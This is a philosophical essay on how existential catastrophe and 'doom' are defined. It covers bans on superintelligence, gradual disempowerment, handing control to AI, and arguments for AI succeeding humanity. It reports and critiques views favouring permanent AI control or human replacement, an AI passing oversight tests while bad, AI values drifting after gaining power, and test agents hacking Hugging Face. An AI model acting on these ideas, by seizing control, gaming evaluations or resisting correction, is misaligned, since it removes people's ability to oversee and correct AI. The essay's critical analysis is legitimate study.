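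Bostrom argued that other ethical views also give us reason to prevent existential catastrophe. One of his examples is the view of the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a vast shared project of justice, knowledge, art and raising children. Extinction would end that project, but people confined to one star could continue it for a very long time. Adams's view therefore gives much weaker support for calling the loss of the galaxies a catastrophe.

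### How much loss is drastic

Greaves suggested that α could be 90%, but said 50% would also be reasonable. She thought some vagueness was desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague. Bostrom used phrases such as "dismally" flawed, meaning that humanity realises only a small part of the value it could have realised.

A more lenient threshold makes little difference to the Solar System case if the baseline is the best attainable future. The table is based on the assumption that value is proportional to the number of galaxies humanity keeps.

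| Loss needed for a catastrophe | Galaxies humanity must keep to avoid one |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 2 billion |
| More than 80% | 800 million |
| More than 90% | 400 million |
| More than 99.999% | 40,000 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky set a numerical threshold in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, a prediction market on competing explanations of how things might go well. An outcome is "okay" if it reaches at least 20% of the maximum attainable value and existing humans don't suffer death or any other awful fate. He measured the maximum by "coherent extrapolated volition", his term for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The 80% row in the table corresponds to this rule. The market's prices show which explanation traders would expect if the outcome were okay, not how likely an okay outcome is.

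The 20% rule protects the long-term future, while the rule about awful fates protects people alive today. One explanation listed on Manifold is exempt from the second rule. If today's civilisation collapses before anyone builds powerful AI, and a wiser one later rises and does better, the outcome counts as okay even if many people now alive die.

Under Yudkowsky's rules, Maya's probability of an outcome that isn't okay could be anywhere from 25% to 45%. She gave classes 1 and 5 less than a fifth of the attainable value, so they aren't okay, and their combined probability is 25%. Class 3, in which AI takes control by force, just reaches the 20% threshold, but it fails if living as an AI's pet is an awful fate. Class 2 has half the attainable value, but it fails if the AI successors kill the people they replace.

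A 20% threshold is hard to justify over any other number. A future with 19% of the attainable value would fail, although on the table's assumption humanity would have 760 million galaxies. Any sharp threshold also treats everything on the same side of it alike, which matters if people use it to make decisions. For example, Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok" is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

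Suppose that one policy gives a 60% chance of a future with 20% of the attainable value and a 40% chance of extinction. Another gives a 55% chance of the best attainable future and a 45% chance of extinction. Both surviving futures meet Yudkowsky's threshold for an OK outcome, so maxipok favours the first policy, which has the higher chance of survival. But the first policy's expected value is only 12% of the maximum, while the second's is 55%. If the threshold were half of the attainable value, the first policy would have no chance of an OK outcome, and maxipok would favour the second. Bostrom said that maxipok isn't a principle of absolute validity.

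Tracking the share of value avoids this problem, and it can also change which dangers look largest. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and the futures in which it survives average 30% of the attainable value. Extinction then accounts for 10 percentage points of expected lost value, and the surviving futures account for 0.9 × 70 = 63. Extinction would be the larger loss only if the surviving futures averaged more than about 89% of the attainable value. In Maya's forecast, 35 of the 45 points of expected loss came from futures in which humans were still alive.

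These numbers depend heavily on what the best future is like. If the best future is galaxies full of happy minds, almost any future people can imagine living in has a tiny share of its value, and nearly all the loss comes from futures in which humanity survives. If it is a just and prosperous Earth, many ordinary futures come close to it in value, and extinction accounts for most of the loss.

### When banning superintelligence counts as a catastrophe

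Under the same definitions, the choice that many worried people see as safest can count as doom. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing until it amounts to omniscience. By early October 2026 Scott Alexander, an influential blogger who takes the danger from AI very seriously, had replied in an open letter that each generation of language models had been more capable than the last, and that he saw no convincing reason why progress should stop just short of human level.

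Alexander nevertheless rejected a permanent ban. He contrasted it with giving scientists the time and resources to make AI safe, and thought it would condemn humanity to "permanent civilizational childhood" or an early death. Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of this way of thinking, quotes the passage in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) and takes Alexander to mean that a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach technological maturity.

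Alexander didn't use that term in the passage, but Bostrom's definitions support Torres's reading. Bostrom's 2002 examples of a crunch included a religious or ecological movement that took over the world and permanently stopped technological progress. In 2013 he described a stable global regime that blocks further technological change as a possible form of permanent stagnation.

A ban on superintelligence wouldn't always count as stagnation. Bostrom wrote that a mature civilisation doesn't have to use every technology, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy the ones it wanted. A civilisation that knew how to build superintelligence and kept choosing not to might therefore be technologically mature. A ban that also suppressed the knowledge would be much more likely to count as stagnation. Enforcing it could also be dangerous. Bostrom warned that a government able to monitor everyone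 or censor information indefinitely would create serious existential risks of its own.

How long the ban lasts also matters. In 2013, Bostrom called even a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the future it might protect, so his definition gives no reason to reject a ban of a century or two. But in 2002 he noted that someone might think a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today. On that view, even a perfectly smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because most people alive today would die first, barring a breakthrough in life extension or widespread freezing of the dead for later revival. He left open whether that view was right.

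Under Greaves's formula, whether a permanent ban on superintelligence counts as doom depends on how likely building it is to succeed. Suppose a galactic future is worth 100, a lasting civilisation without superintelligence is worth 1, and failure is worth 0. If building superintelligence has a 10% chance of success, the future has an expected value of 10, and a permanent ban destroys 90% of that. If the chance is only 1%, the expected value is 1, and the ban destroys none of it.

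Now suppose a civilisation without superintelligence is worth 50, perhaps because a good life on Earth already contains much of what matters. With a 10% chance of success, the ban raises expected value from 10 to 50. Greaves discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe", which Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had suggested for events that are as good as existential catastrophes are bad. The same ban could be a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe, depending on how likely success is and how good life would be without superintelligence.

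Greaves also noted that never settling space might not be an "event". A treaty banning superintelligence is clearly an event, but if humanity simply never got round to building it, the future might be exactly the same as under the treaty without containing any event that people would call a catastrophe.

Torres mainly objects that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligence to run the world and don't care about a civilisation spread across many galaxies, while the tiny group that wants these things has enormous influence over what happens. Torres cites no survey for this and presumably means it as rhetoric. They also call Alexander a "pro-extinctionist", but the quoted passage doesn't establish this, since he could want superintelligence eventually and still want humans to survive it.

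The criticism doesn't depend on that label. If most people would be content with a long future on Earth, calling that future a catastrophe overrules their judgement about their own lives. Someone who shares Alexander's view could answer that these people might also be deciding for a vast number of descendants. That answer assumes it is a loss if those descendants never exist, which many people don't accept.

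### Whose ideal

Critics say that definitions based on lost potential present one contested ideal as if it were humanity's own. Torres describes the ideal as a "simplistic utilitarian goal of maximizing 'value'". Bostrom's assumptions about the value of lives do come from a simplified form of utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total well-being as possible. Under these assumptions, losing uninhabited galaxies could be worse than any war in history.

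*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk unnecessarily high, so that violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though he also wrote that an "endurable" risk could still be horrible and unacceptable. Under his definition, the two world wars weren't existential catastrophes, but a future in which life in the Solar System was comfortable could be one if nothing of value happened in the galaxies beyond it.

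Bostrom replied in 2013 that any judgement about risk needs some standard. A risk is the prospect of something bad, so nobody can say how serious it is without saying what counts as bad. Using today's world as the baseline still relies on such a standard, because it treats present conditions as good enough to measure the future by, and losing what we have as worse than missing what we could have had. Counting only extinction as doom relies on one too, since some people, such as the negative utilitarians mentioned earlier, doubt that extinction would be bad. Greaves also mentions people who think humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without us.

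This shows that a definition of doom used to set priorities needs some ideal, but not that the ideal should be utilitarian. Bostrom had a better defence against that charge. He accepted that our present understanding of value may be confused, and concluded that we should keep our ability to find out what matters and to act on what we learn. He imagined a perfectly reliable genie offering humanity any future it wanted. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, he thought, they might still choose a future that looked best but turned out to be dismally flawed.

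Someone who rejects utilitarianism can accept this argument, because it doesn't depend on a particular view of the best future. But it doesn't settle the disputed cases. People confined to the Solar System could keep thinking about what matters for a very long time, but they couldn't affect the galaxies. A ban on superintelligence would leave the galaxies within reach in principle, but might deny people the tools to get there.

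## When humans survive but hand control to AI

Handing control to AI could be the kind of wish that worried Bostrom, one that looks best but turns out to be flawed. In class 4, people consent to the transfer and live well afterwards, perhaps with more wealth, health and free time than anyone has had before. But they no longer decide where their civilisation goes, and they can't take that power back.

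A future in which people live happily but have permanently lost control to AI is doom if "doom" means permanent loss of control, but a success if it means death or misery. Maya's p(doom) changed by 25 points depending on whether she counted this future as doom.

In a 2026 essay for the *New York Times*, the columnist Ezra Klein described the choice as a deal offered to Americans. If they press a red button, China becomes the leading superpower, so far ahead that Americans can barely follow the frontier of technology. In return they become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and machines to do their work, but they can never regain control. Klein wrote that many people in AI companies imagine a more extreme version of this future, with AI in China's place. Some of the example's force comes from national rivalry, which may not apply to a machine that wants nothing for itself.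 But anyone who would refuse to press the button because they value self-government also has a reason to refuse to hand control to AI.

### How people could lose control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how humans could lose control through many small changes, without any single decisive act. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If an institution treats these people badly enough, they stop working or refuse to obey, so it has a reason to look after them even if its officials are unkind.

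Each job that AI takes over gives companies and governments less reason to serve people's interests. Workers can't pressure a company by striking if machines do the work. People may still vote, but their votes carry less weight if neither the treasury nor the army depends on them. Losing influence in one area also causes losses in others, since companies that no longer need people can lobby for laws that speed up automation. Kulveit and his co-authors thought this process, which doesn't require any AI to deceive anyone or seize power, could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and they called that an existential catastrophe.

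In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, describes the same danger. He writes that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, and a state could draw its revenue from the output of data centres instead of people's wages. Ordinary people might then have little or no say in how a country is run.

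People disagree about which kind of need for ordinary people protects them from the powerful. In an online discussion with Kulveit in 2025, one participant argued that the powerful have always needed the labour of the masses but treated them badly for most of history, and began to treat them better only when firearms made mass armies worth having. Kulveit replied that one form of power can buy another. For instance, a state that doesn't depend on taxes can hire mercenaries to pacify its population. If the participant was right, people could keep their jobs and still lose their protection once machines replace infantry.

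Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from his October 2026 Harvard lecture, describes how competition could lead people to hand control to AI. OpenAI published it with a note that the views are the author's own. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any competitor that relies on people. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to give up control. If this happens across the world economy, markets may come to serve machines as much as people, or more.

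Ball says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that human primacy will end. He says people expect this because they think it is inevitable, and he rejects that view. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that believers who had heard about today's AI five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is some evidence that they misjudged the speed of change, but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because competition would push people out only once companies did better without them. Ball admitted that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous companies began to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

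### Matthew Barnett's two verdicts

In a 2023 forum comment, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett described his "modal tale of AI doom", the version he thought most likely. AI systems improve step by step, and within one to ten years they go from producing 10% of economic output to producing nearly all of it. Humans retire because their labour is worth little, and they cede power while keeping the titles. At first almost all the AIs are content to work for people, although their values differ slightly from what serving people would require. Those values then drift until the AIs decide to follow their own rules, and humans end up disempowered or extinct. Barnett didn't put the chance of this above 50%, but he wrote that it would be "very bad" and that he wasn't sure what to do about it, because it could happen even with near-perfect alignment and no deception.

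By 2025 Barnett had co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He and his colleagues published an essay arguing that full automation is inevitable and that people should speed it up. Kulveit compared it with the 2023 comment and found much the same forecast but the opposite verdict. He also noticed that the essay left out Barnett's 2023 argument that if the AIs weren't deceiving anyone, people could ask them to predict the outcome and help prevent it. The new essay treated the outcome as something nobody could prevent.

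Kulveit suspected that people who stake their careers and fortunes on automation work hard not to see that they have a choice. One participant in the discussion called this a personal attack, and another thought that Barnett and his colleagues had held similar views long before they founded the company. The gap in the argument matters more than anyone's motives. The likelihood of a bad outcome is no reason to hurry towards it if people can foresee and avoid it.

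Barnett replied that Kulveit had inferred too large a change. He said he still largely agreed with his old comment, and the scenario was still his best guess for how things could go wrong, but he had used the word "disempowerment" too loosely. He now distinguished violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, from voluntary disempowerment, in which people transfer power through legal and economic processes. He considered the violent kind morally bad and the voluntary kind probably good, or at least neutral. He also thought faster AI development could save billions of lives through better medicine, and that this justified a low risk of violent disempowerment.

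Someone who adopts this distinction could greatly lower her p(doom) without changing her forecast. Barnett's 2023 story fits neither kind neatly, though, because people retire and give up power voluntarily, but nobody agrees to the later step in which the AIs stop listening to them. Since he still describes the scenario as things going wrong, his verdict on the whole story may have changed less than Kulveit thought. He has more clearly changed how he judges the first half of the story when nothing bad follows.

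Another participant asked Barnett about a case in which AIs peacefully and legally buy up farmland for other uses, and people can no longer feed themselves. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if a large fraction of humans became destitute and died, but he thought this unlikely because automation would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. He expected people to live on welfare, charity, family support, interest and dividends, asset sales, and jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

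Great wealth would make it cheap to support everyone, but it wouldn't give those in control a reason to do so. People depend on governments for welfare and on courts to enforce the property rights behind their dividends. If the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* is real, they would gradually lose influence over both. Barnett's mild judgment of voluntary disempowerment therefore depends on a forecast that people would be treated well after losing most of their bargaining power.

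### The handover debate of 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its six authors don't believe people can prevent superintelligence, but they want to delay it until 2040. They would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario but is not a co-author, calls it a wish list, not a prediction, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It shows a wise American government making only good choices while other countries act as they realistically would. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to jointly control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres.

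The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. After three weeks in San Francisco, she had found that many people there saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who builds AI at a large company, told her that he didn't prefer this future but saw no other option, and that it was still much better than everybody dying. A handover is a gain compared with extinction but a loss compared with the self-government that people have now. Neither Teslo nor Ball counted how many people see AI rule as one of the better outcomes, so their impressions don't show how common the view is.

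Teslo was replying partly to Alexander's *Against Against Handover*, which defends handover. Alexander distinguishes handover from what he calls "true successionism", the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or trample on their interests. He considers that view very bad. He uses "handoverism" to mean putting human interests first while believing that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best.

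He argues mainly from the liberal view of government, on which the state exists to help individuals achieve their own goals and provides services such as public order and redistribution. He expects us to let robots collect rubbish if they can do it more safely than people, and he sees no reason to treat the presidency differently. He thinks a robot president sounds strange mainly because people have a nationalist picture of politics, in which having a leader from their own group lets them feel that they are on top.

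Alexander describes five versions of handover, from weakest to strongest. The weakest is "Kemalist AI", a name that recalls Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army long saw itself as the guardian of his republic. In this version, elected humans go on governing, but AI soldiers remain loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person. Alexander argues that would-be tyrants fail today because workers and soldiers would turn against them. Once machines replace both, whoever commands the machines can take over. Even if the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs all had to approve every order, they could conspire.

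In "President Claude", a constitutional amendment allows an AI to stand for election. The AI is assumed to be wiser, kinder and more honest than its human rivals. In "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI on their political views, and these AIs negotiate and vote on laws. Citizens can overrule their own AI at any time. The strongest version, "God", lets a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, though she isn't certain.

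Only "God" clearly belongs in class 4. An elected AI could lose the next election, and citizens who can overrule their representatives still make the final decision, so both arrangements could belong in class 6, where humans stay in control. Kemalist AI is harder to place because humans make the laws, but AI soldiers decide which orders threaten democracy, and no human force could overrule them. Two people could agree on every detail of this system and still disagree about whether humans had lost control.

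Alexander and Barnett both defend some transfers of power to AI. Barnett mainly asks how the AIs got power, while Alexander asks whether they serve human interests once they have it. The table shows how their tests and the two simple definitions of doom apply to four futures in which humans never regain control.

| Future | Doom is loss of control | Doom is death or misery | Barnett | Alexander |
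|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree to AI rule and live well | Doom | Not doom | Good or neutral | Acceptable |
| People agree to AI rule and later live badly | Doom | Doom | Bad if many become destitute and die | Bad |
| AI seizes power and people live well | Doom | Not doom | Bad | Unclear |
| AI seizes power and people live badly | Doom | Doom | Bad | Bad |

People who would call all four doom need a reason to value human control even when life is good. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball gave a historical one, arguing that humans built civilisation, so its direction should remain a human conversation even if AI joins in. The reviewer agreed that humans should stay in charge but thought Ball's case was weak because it gave no role to virtue or value. Founding a country doesn't entitle its founders to rule it forever, so the history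 of civilisation doesn't by itself show that humans should keep control.

A stronger reason is that directing one's own life is part of living well. If a guardian always chose the right job, home and friends for an adult who was capable of choosing them herself, the adult might be healthier and richer than her neighbours, but many people would still think she had lost something important. Others would say she had lost only the chance to make mistakes, and they would probably accept Alexander's comparison between a president and a rubbish collector.

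Even if government is only a service, customers rely on being able to change providers. They can dismiss a bad rubbish collector without proving that he is malicious. The case for handing control to AI therefore depends on whether people would really have agreed to it, whether they could undo it, and how much they could learn about the AI beforehand.

### Whose consent is needed

People can consent to each small step of a process without consenting to the result. Suppose a hundred companies would all prefer a world in which every company keeps human managers. A company that replaces its managers with AI while the others keep theirs wins customers, and a company that keeps its managers while the others replace theirs goes bankrupt. All hundred therefore replace their managers, and none of them wanted that outcome. Every transaction was legal and nobody used force, so the process was voluntary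 in Barnett's sense. In a case like this, only a collective decision, such as a law or treaty that binds every company, could show whether people wanted the outcome.

President Claude would need a constitutional amendment and an election, which are real collective decisions. But only Americans would make them, and Alexander describes the AI soldiers as loyal to democracy and to the interests of the American people. Everyone else would share the planet with that army without having had a vote. "God" identifies the people who must satisfy themselves about the AI only as "we". Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, much as Torres did about the pursuit of superintelligence.

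It isn't obvious that most people would say yes. Klein describes a television interview in which host Jon Stewart joked about the "utopia" that AI companies promise. His guest, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic to warn about extinction, answered that he believed in that utopia and expected a world without jobs, in which people share the profits of an automated economy. Klein writes that most people react with disbelief to calling such a world a utopia. This is his impression, not polling data, but it suggests that the people building AI shouldn't assume that others share their hopes.

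Time pressure makes consent harder to obtain. Alexander explains that Plan A's agreement with China would have to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Arms-control treaties tend to break down, as New START did when it expired in 2026. Plan A estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which a cheating government could use to build a dangerous military AI in a little over a decade. Better hardware and algorithms would eventually make cheating easy. A decade or two is long enough for several elections but may be too short for billions of people to reach a settled view on a permanent change in who governs them.

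Teslo's acquaintance accepted AI rule because he saw no alternative except death. Agreement under those conditions shows which of two futures people fear less, not that they would choose either freely. Alexander could fairly answer that refusing AI rule doesn't guarantee self-government. If a president seizes power with obedient robot soldiers, the people under him won't have consented either.

### Whether people could take control back

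Handing control to an AI is much less risky if people can undo it. Suppose a future under a benevolent AI is worth 100, one under human control is worth 60, and one under a bad AI is worth 0. If people are 50% sure that the AI is benevolent, a permanent handover has an expected value of 50, so they should keep control. If they could notice a bad AI and remove it before it did lasting harm, they would get 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80. With these values, a permanent handover beats human control only if people are more than 60% sure the AI is benevolent, while a reversible one is worth trying at any probability above zero.

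These numbers already include the value people place on control. Someone who values self-government highly might score human control at 95, and would then want to be more than 95% sure before giving it up permanently.

To take control back, people would need more than the legal right to do so. They would need to know how to run power grids, courts and armies, and they would need some leverage over whoever was running them. In Kulveit's account, gradual disempowerment removes both. Competition is another obstacle, since a country that brought back human managers might fall behind its rivals, as the companies in Ball's example would. Citizens in the Parliament of Angels could overrule their AIs at any time, but after fifty years of leaving thousands of pages of legislation to the AIs, few would know when they needed to.

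Alexander has a serious argument for making some transfers of control permanent. Any mechanism that lets humans take power back from AI also lets a particular group of humans take it for themselves. With advanced enough technology, he argues, a dictator who won once could entrench himself forever. AI soldiers that nobody can reprogram would block this way of seizing power, but they would also make it impossible to correct a mistake in how their makers defined democracy.

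This reasoning favours an irreversible handover if human tyranny is the greater danger, and a reversible one if bad AI is. OpenAI's official position, in *People must remain in control of the future*, is that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. By that standard, a permanent handover is a failure however happy people are under it.

### Whether anyone could check the AI first

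Alexander expects readers to resist the assumption that President Claude really is good. He answers that a machine can cut a far straighter edge than a human hand can, so people shouldn't assume that an AI must have human failings. But people can check an edge with a ruler. They have no comparable way to measure an AI's benevolence, and Teslo doubts that they could ever be sure of it.

Testing an AI helps only if a bad one would behave differently from a good one. Suppose people are 80% sure that an AI is benevolent, and they run a test that good AIs always pass and bad ones pass a quarter of the time. If the AI passes, they should be about 94% sure, since 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94. If a bad AI would be clever enough to recognise the test and always pass, they should still be 80% sure after a pass, however many tests of the same kind they run. A cleverer AI is more likely to be able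 to do this, and an AI fit to govern the world would be very clever.

OpenAI writes that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. It wants to limit how much smarter than people AI systems may become, and to loosen the limits as safety techniques improve. To measure capability, it currently favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity does not measure a model's intentions. Because monitoring has become harder, the company also wants the first checkpoint to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

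Checking AI is already hard. The Harvard Crimson reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong and respond properly. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) also quotes his worry that powerful systems could leak or be stolen while their developers delayed them for safety reasons. Holding a system back to test it longer therefore carries its own risk.

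Alexander could reply that voters can't verify human politicians either. They regularly elect strangers based on speeches and reputations, and he thinks many current politicians are very bad. But voters can recover from a mistake about a politician who must stand again in four years and who depends on thousands of officials to carry out his orders. Handing over power permanently on the same evidence would be far more reckless.

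Even a perfect test of the AIs' values on the day of the handover wouldn't be enough. In Barnett's 2023 story, the AIs are honest and almost perfectly aligned when people give them power, but their values change later. People would have to keep checking the AIs for as long as the AIs ruled, and hold on to enough power to act on the results.

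## Whether replacing humanity with AI would be a catastrophe

In class 2, humans no longer exist to enjoy or regret the result, as they would after a handover, and flourishing AI systems carry on civilisation in their place. Alexander's "true successionism" covers only the violent or callous version of this. Other writers use "successionism" for any view on which it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, and some people who hold such views reject force.

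Some people who would accept AI replacing humanity also build AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter, Sigal Samuel, that it would be okay if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in AIs because they were trained on human writing. Samuel calls the view highly influential, but the guest list isn't enough to tell how many of the guests' colleagues share it.

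### Three routes to a world without humans

Suppose a thousand years from now there are no humans, and a civilisation of contented machines fills the Earth. The machines may have killed everyone. People may have stopped having children because they preferred to leave the world to the machines. Or people may have changed themselves, one implant or edited gene at a time, until no biological human was left. All three histories lead to the same end state, but few people would judge them alike.

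Philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humans should engineer their own extinction once they can create artificial beings with much better lives. Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, people could choose to have artificial children, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. If each generation were half the size of the one before, today's population of 8.3 billion would die out in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

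Greaves thinks that gradual change in our descendants wouldn't be a concern in itself, even if they came to count as a different species. Similarly, she says that replacement by AI "need not be a catastrophe" from an impartial point of view if the new beings are as intelligent and sentient as we are. (A sentient being can have experiences that feel good or bad.) So if existential catastrophe were defined in terms of extinction, she would count the premature end of all intelligent, sentient life from Earth, but not the end of *Homo sapiens* alone.

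This impartial standard gives surprisingly little weight to killing. If machines killed 8.3 billion people who each had forty years left, they would destroy about 330 billion years of life. Bostrom's figure for a long human future on Earth alone, 10¹⁸ years of life, is about three million times as large. If the machines then built a civilisation of equal or greater value, the long-term loss would be tiny, and a definition based on long-term value might not count the killings, the worst crime in history, as an existential catastrophe. A definition of "doom" that includes them needs a condition about the people alive at the time, like Yudkowsky's rule about awful fates.

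### AI as humanity's offspring

Successionists often describe AI as humanity's child. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he was less alarmed than many people because he saw future machines as our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* collects this and similar statements and criticises the view behind them. Parents expect their children to outlive them, to hold some values the parents find strange, and to run the world eventually, and they don't think of this as a disaster. If AI systems inherit our knowledge and begin with our help, leaving the world to them might be more like leaving a house to one's children than losing it to burglars.

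Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training systems through rewards), made a similar comparison in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He said we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. He also found it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that kinship isn't enough. He would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even though they would be our descendants. He thought people should try to give AI good values, as they would a child, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, but agreed that teaching general principles was reasonable. So even if AI is our offspring, whether we should be glad to be succeeded by it depends on how it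 turns out.

The comparison is also weak because children usually succeed parents who would have died anyway, and having one child doesn't require parents to give up the others. It fits a machine civilisation that outlived a humanity destroyed by an asteroid well, but fits one that replaced a humanity that could have gone on badly. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. That is a reason to create them, but they could provide this benefit without replacing human descendants.

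### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton also gave Patel a four-step argument that succession will happen whether or not people welcome it:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
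4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He called these steps "clear and sure to happen", and Patel agreed with all four. But all four together can be much less likely than any one of them. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, all four would have about a 66% chance. The first step also doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable, because countries can agree to ban something without sharing a view of how to run the world. However, treaties often fail, and a ban on superintelligence would have to last indefinitely to prove Sutton wrong.

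The fourth step is plausible as a comparison between species but much less so within one, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. Elon Musk made the comparison between species when he told *The Economist* that it was hard to imagine a chimpanzee being in charge of humans, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026). That is hard to imagine, but chimpanzees still exist. Even if all four steps are true, they only establish that humans will lose power, which could mean class 3 or class 4. Sutton's use of "succession" is wide enough to cover this, since he includes power passing to "augmented humans" and his argument contains no step in which ordinary humans disappear.

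An inevitable outcome can still be bad. Death has been inevitable for everyone so far, and people still try to postpone it and to avoid painful kinds. Sutton accepts this much. He told Patel that succession could have good, less good and bad outcomes, and he offered separate reasons for welcoming it:

- People have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years, and finding out how intelligence works would be a great success in that effort.
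- Humanity has a poor record. Sutton thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.
- The universe is passing from an age of replication to an age of design. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Humans can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers could understand and improve what they make.

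Only the point about humanity's record involves a comparison between futures, and it doesn't help decide which change to choose. Patel answered that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. A later stage of the universe isn't necessarily better than an earlier one, since planets came after stars but aren't an improvement on them.

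Sutton also appeals to modesty. He warned against feeling entitled to control the future because "we are here first", and thought it rather aggressive to insist that the world develop as one wishes. Faggella's podcast episode *Richard Sutton* has the subtitle "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". But the people who build superintelligence would also be imposing a future on everyone else, probably a more permanent one than most governments have imposed. So modesty is at least as good a reason to delay an irreversible step as to take it.

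In 2023 Sutton had described something closer to coexistence. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a talk in which Sutton said that people should treat some AI systems more like citizens than tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be wrong. He thought AIs might eventually become our "successors" if people tried to hold them down. The panel broadly agreed that technological progress has often suffered unforeseen setbacks and that individual decisions can matter. If they can, succession may be less inevitable than the four steps suggest.

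### Shiller's case for better lives

Shiller argues that it would be good to replace ourselves with AI even if we could easily refuse. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

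Shiller then argues from what we owe to future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to make ourselves a little richer by ruining the climate, even if the people living in the ruined climate would never have been born otherwise. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we ought to greatly improve future lives when doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. If our actions determine who will exist, we can't make any particular future person better or worse off. We can only choose between a group with better lives and a group with worse ones, so a rule against choosing the worse group is hard to distinguish from a rule in favour of choosing the better one.

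The rest of Shiller's argument depends on resources being limited. Suppose that an island can support either 1,000 humans with a well-being of 5 each or 10,000 artificial people with a well-being of 9 each. The artificial people have more well-being both in total and on average. Shiller thinks it doesn't matter that they are made of silicon, just as it doesn't matter which of two possible children a couple has unless one would have a better life. He concludes that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do. He leaves open whether we would have a duty to do it, and he wouldn't stop anyone from having natural children.

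Shiller answers three objections. One is that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. He replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could include whatever imperfections turned out to help. Another is that medicine might perfect humans instead. He expects that to be harder than designing new beings, and adds that perfected humans would still need farmland and living space. The third is that humans add to the world's variety. He thinks designed beings could be more varied, and that a small human community would be enough to preserve whatever value there is in the species existing.

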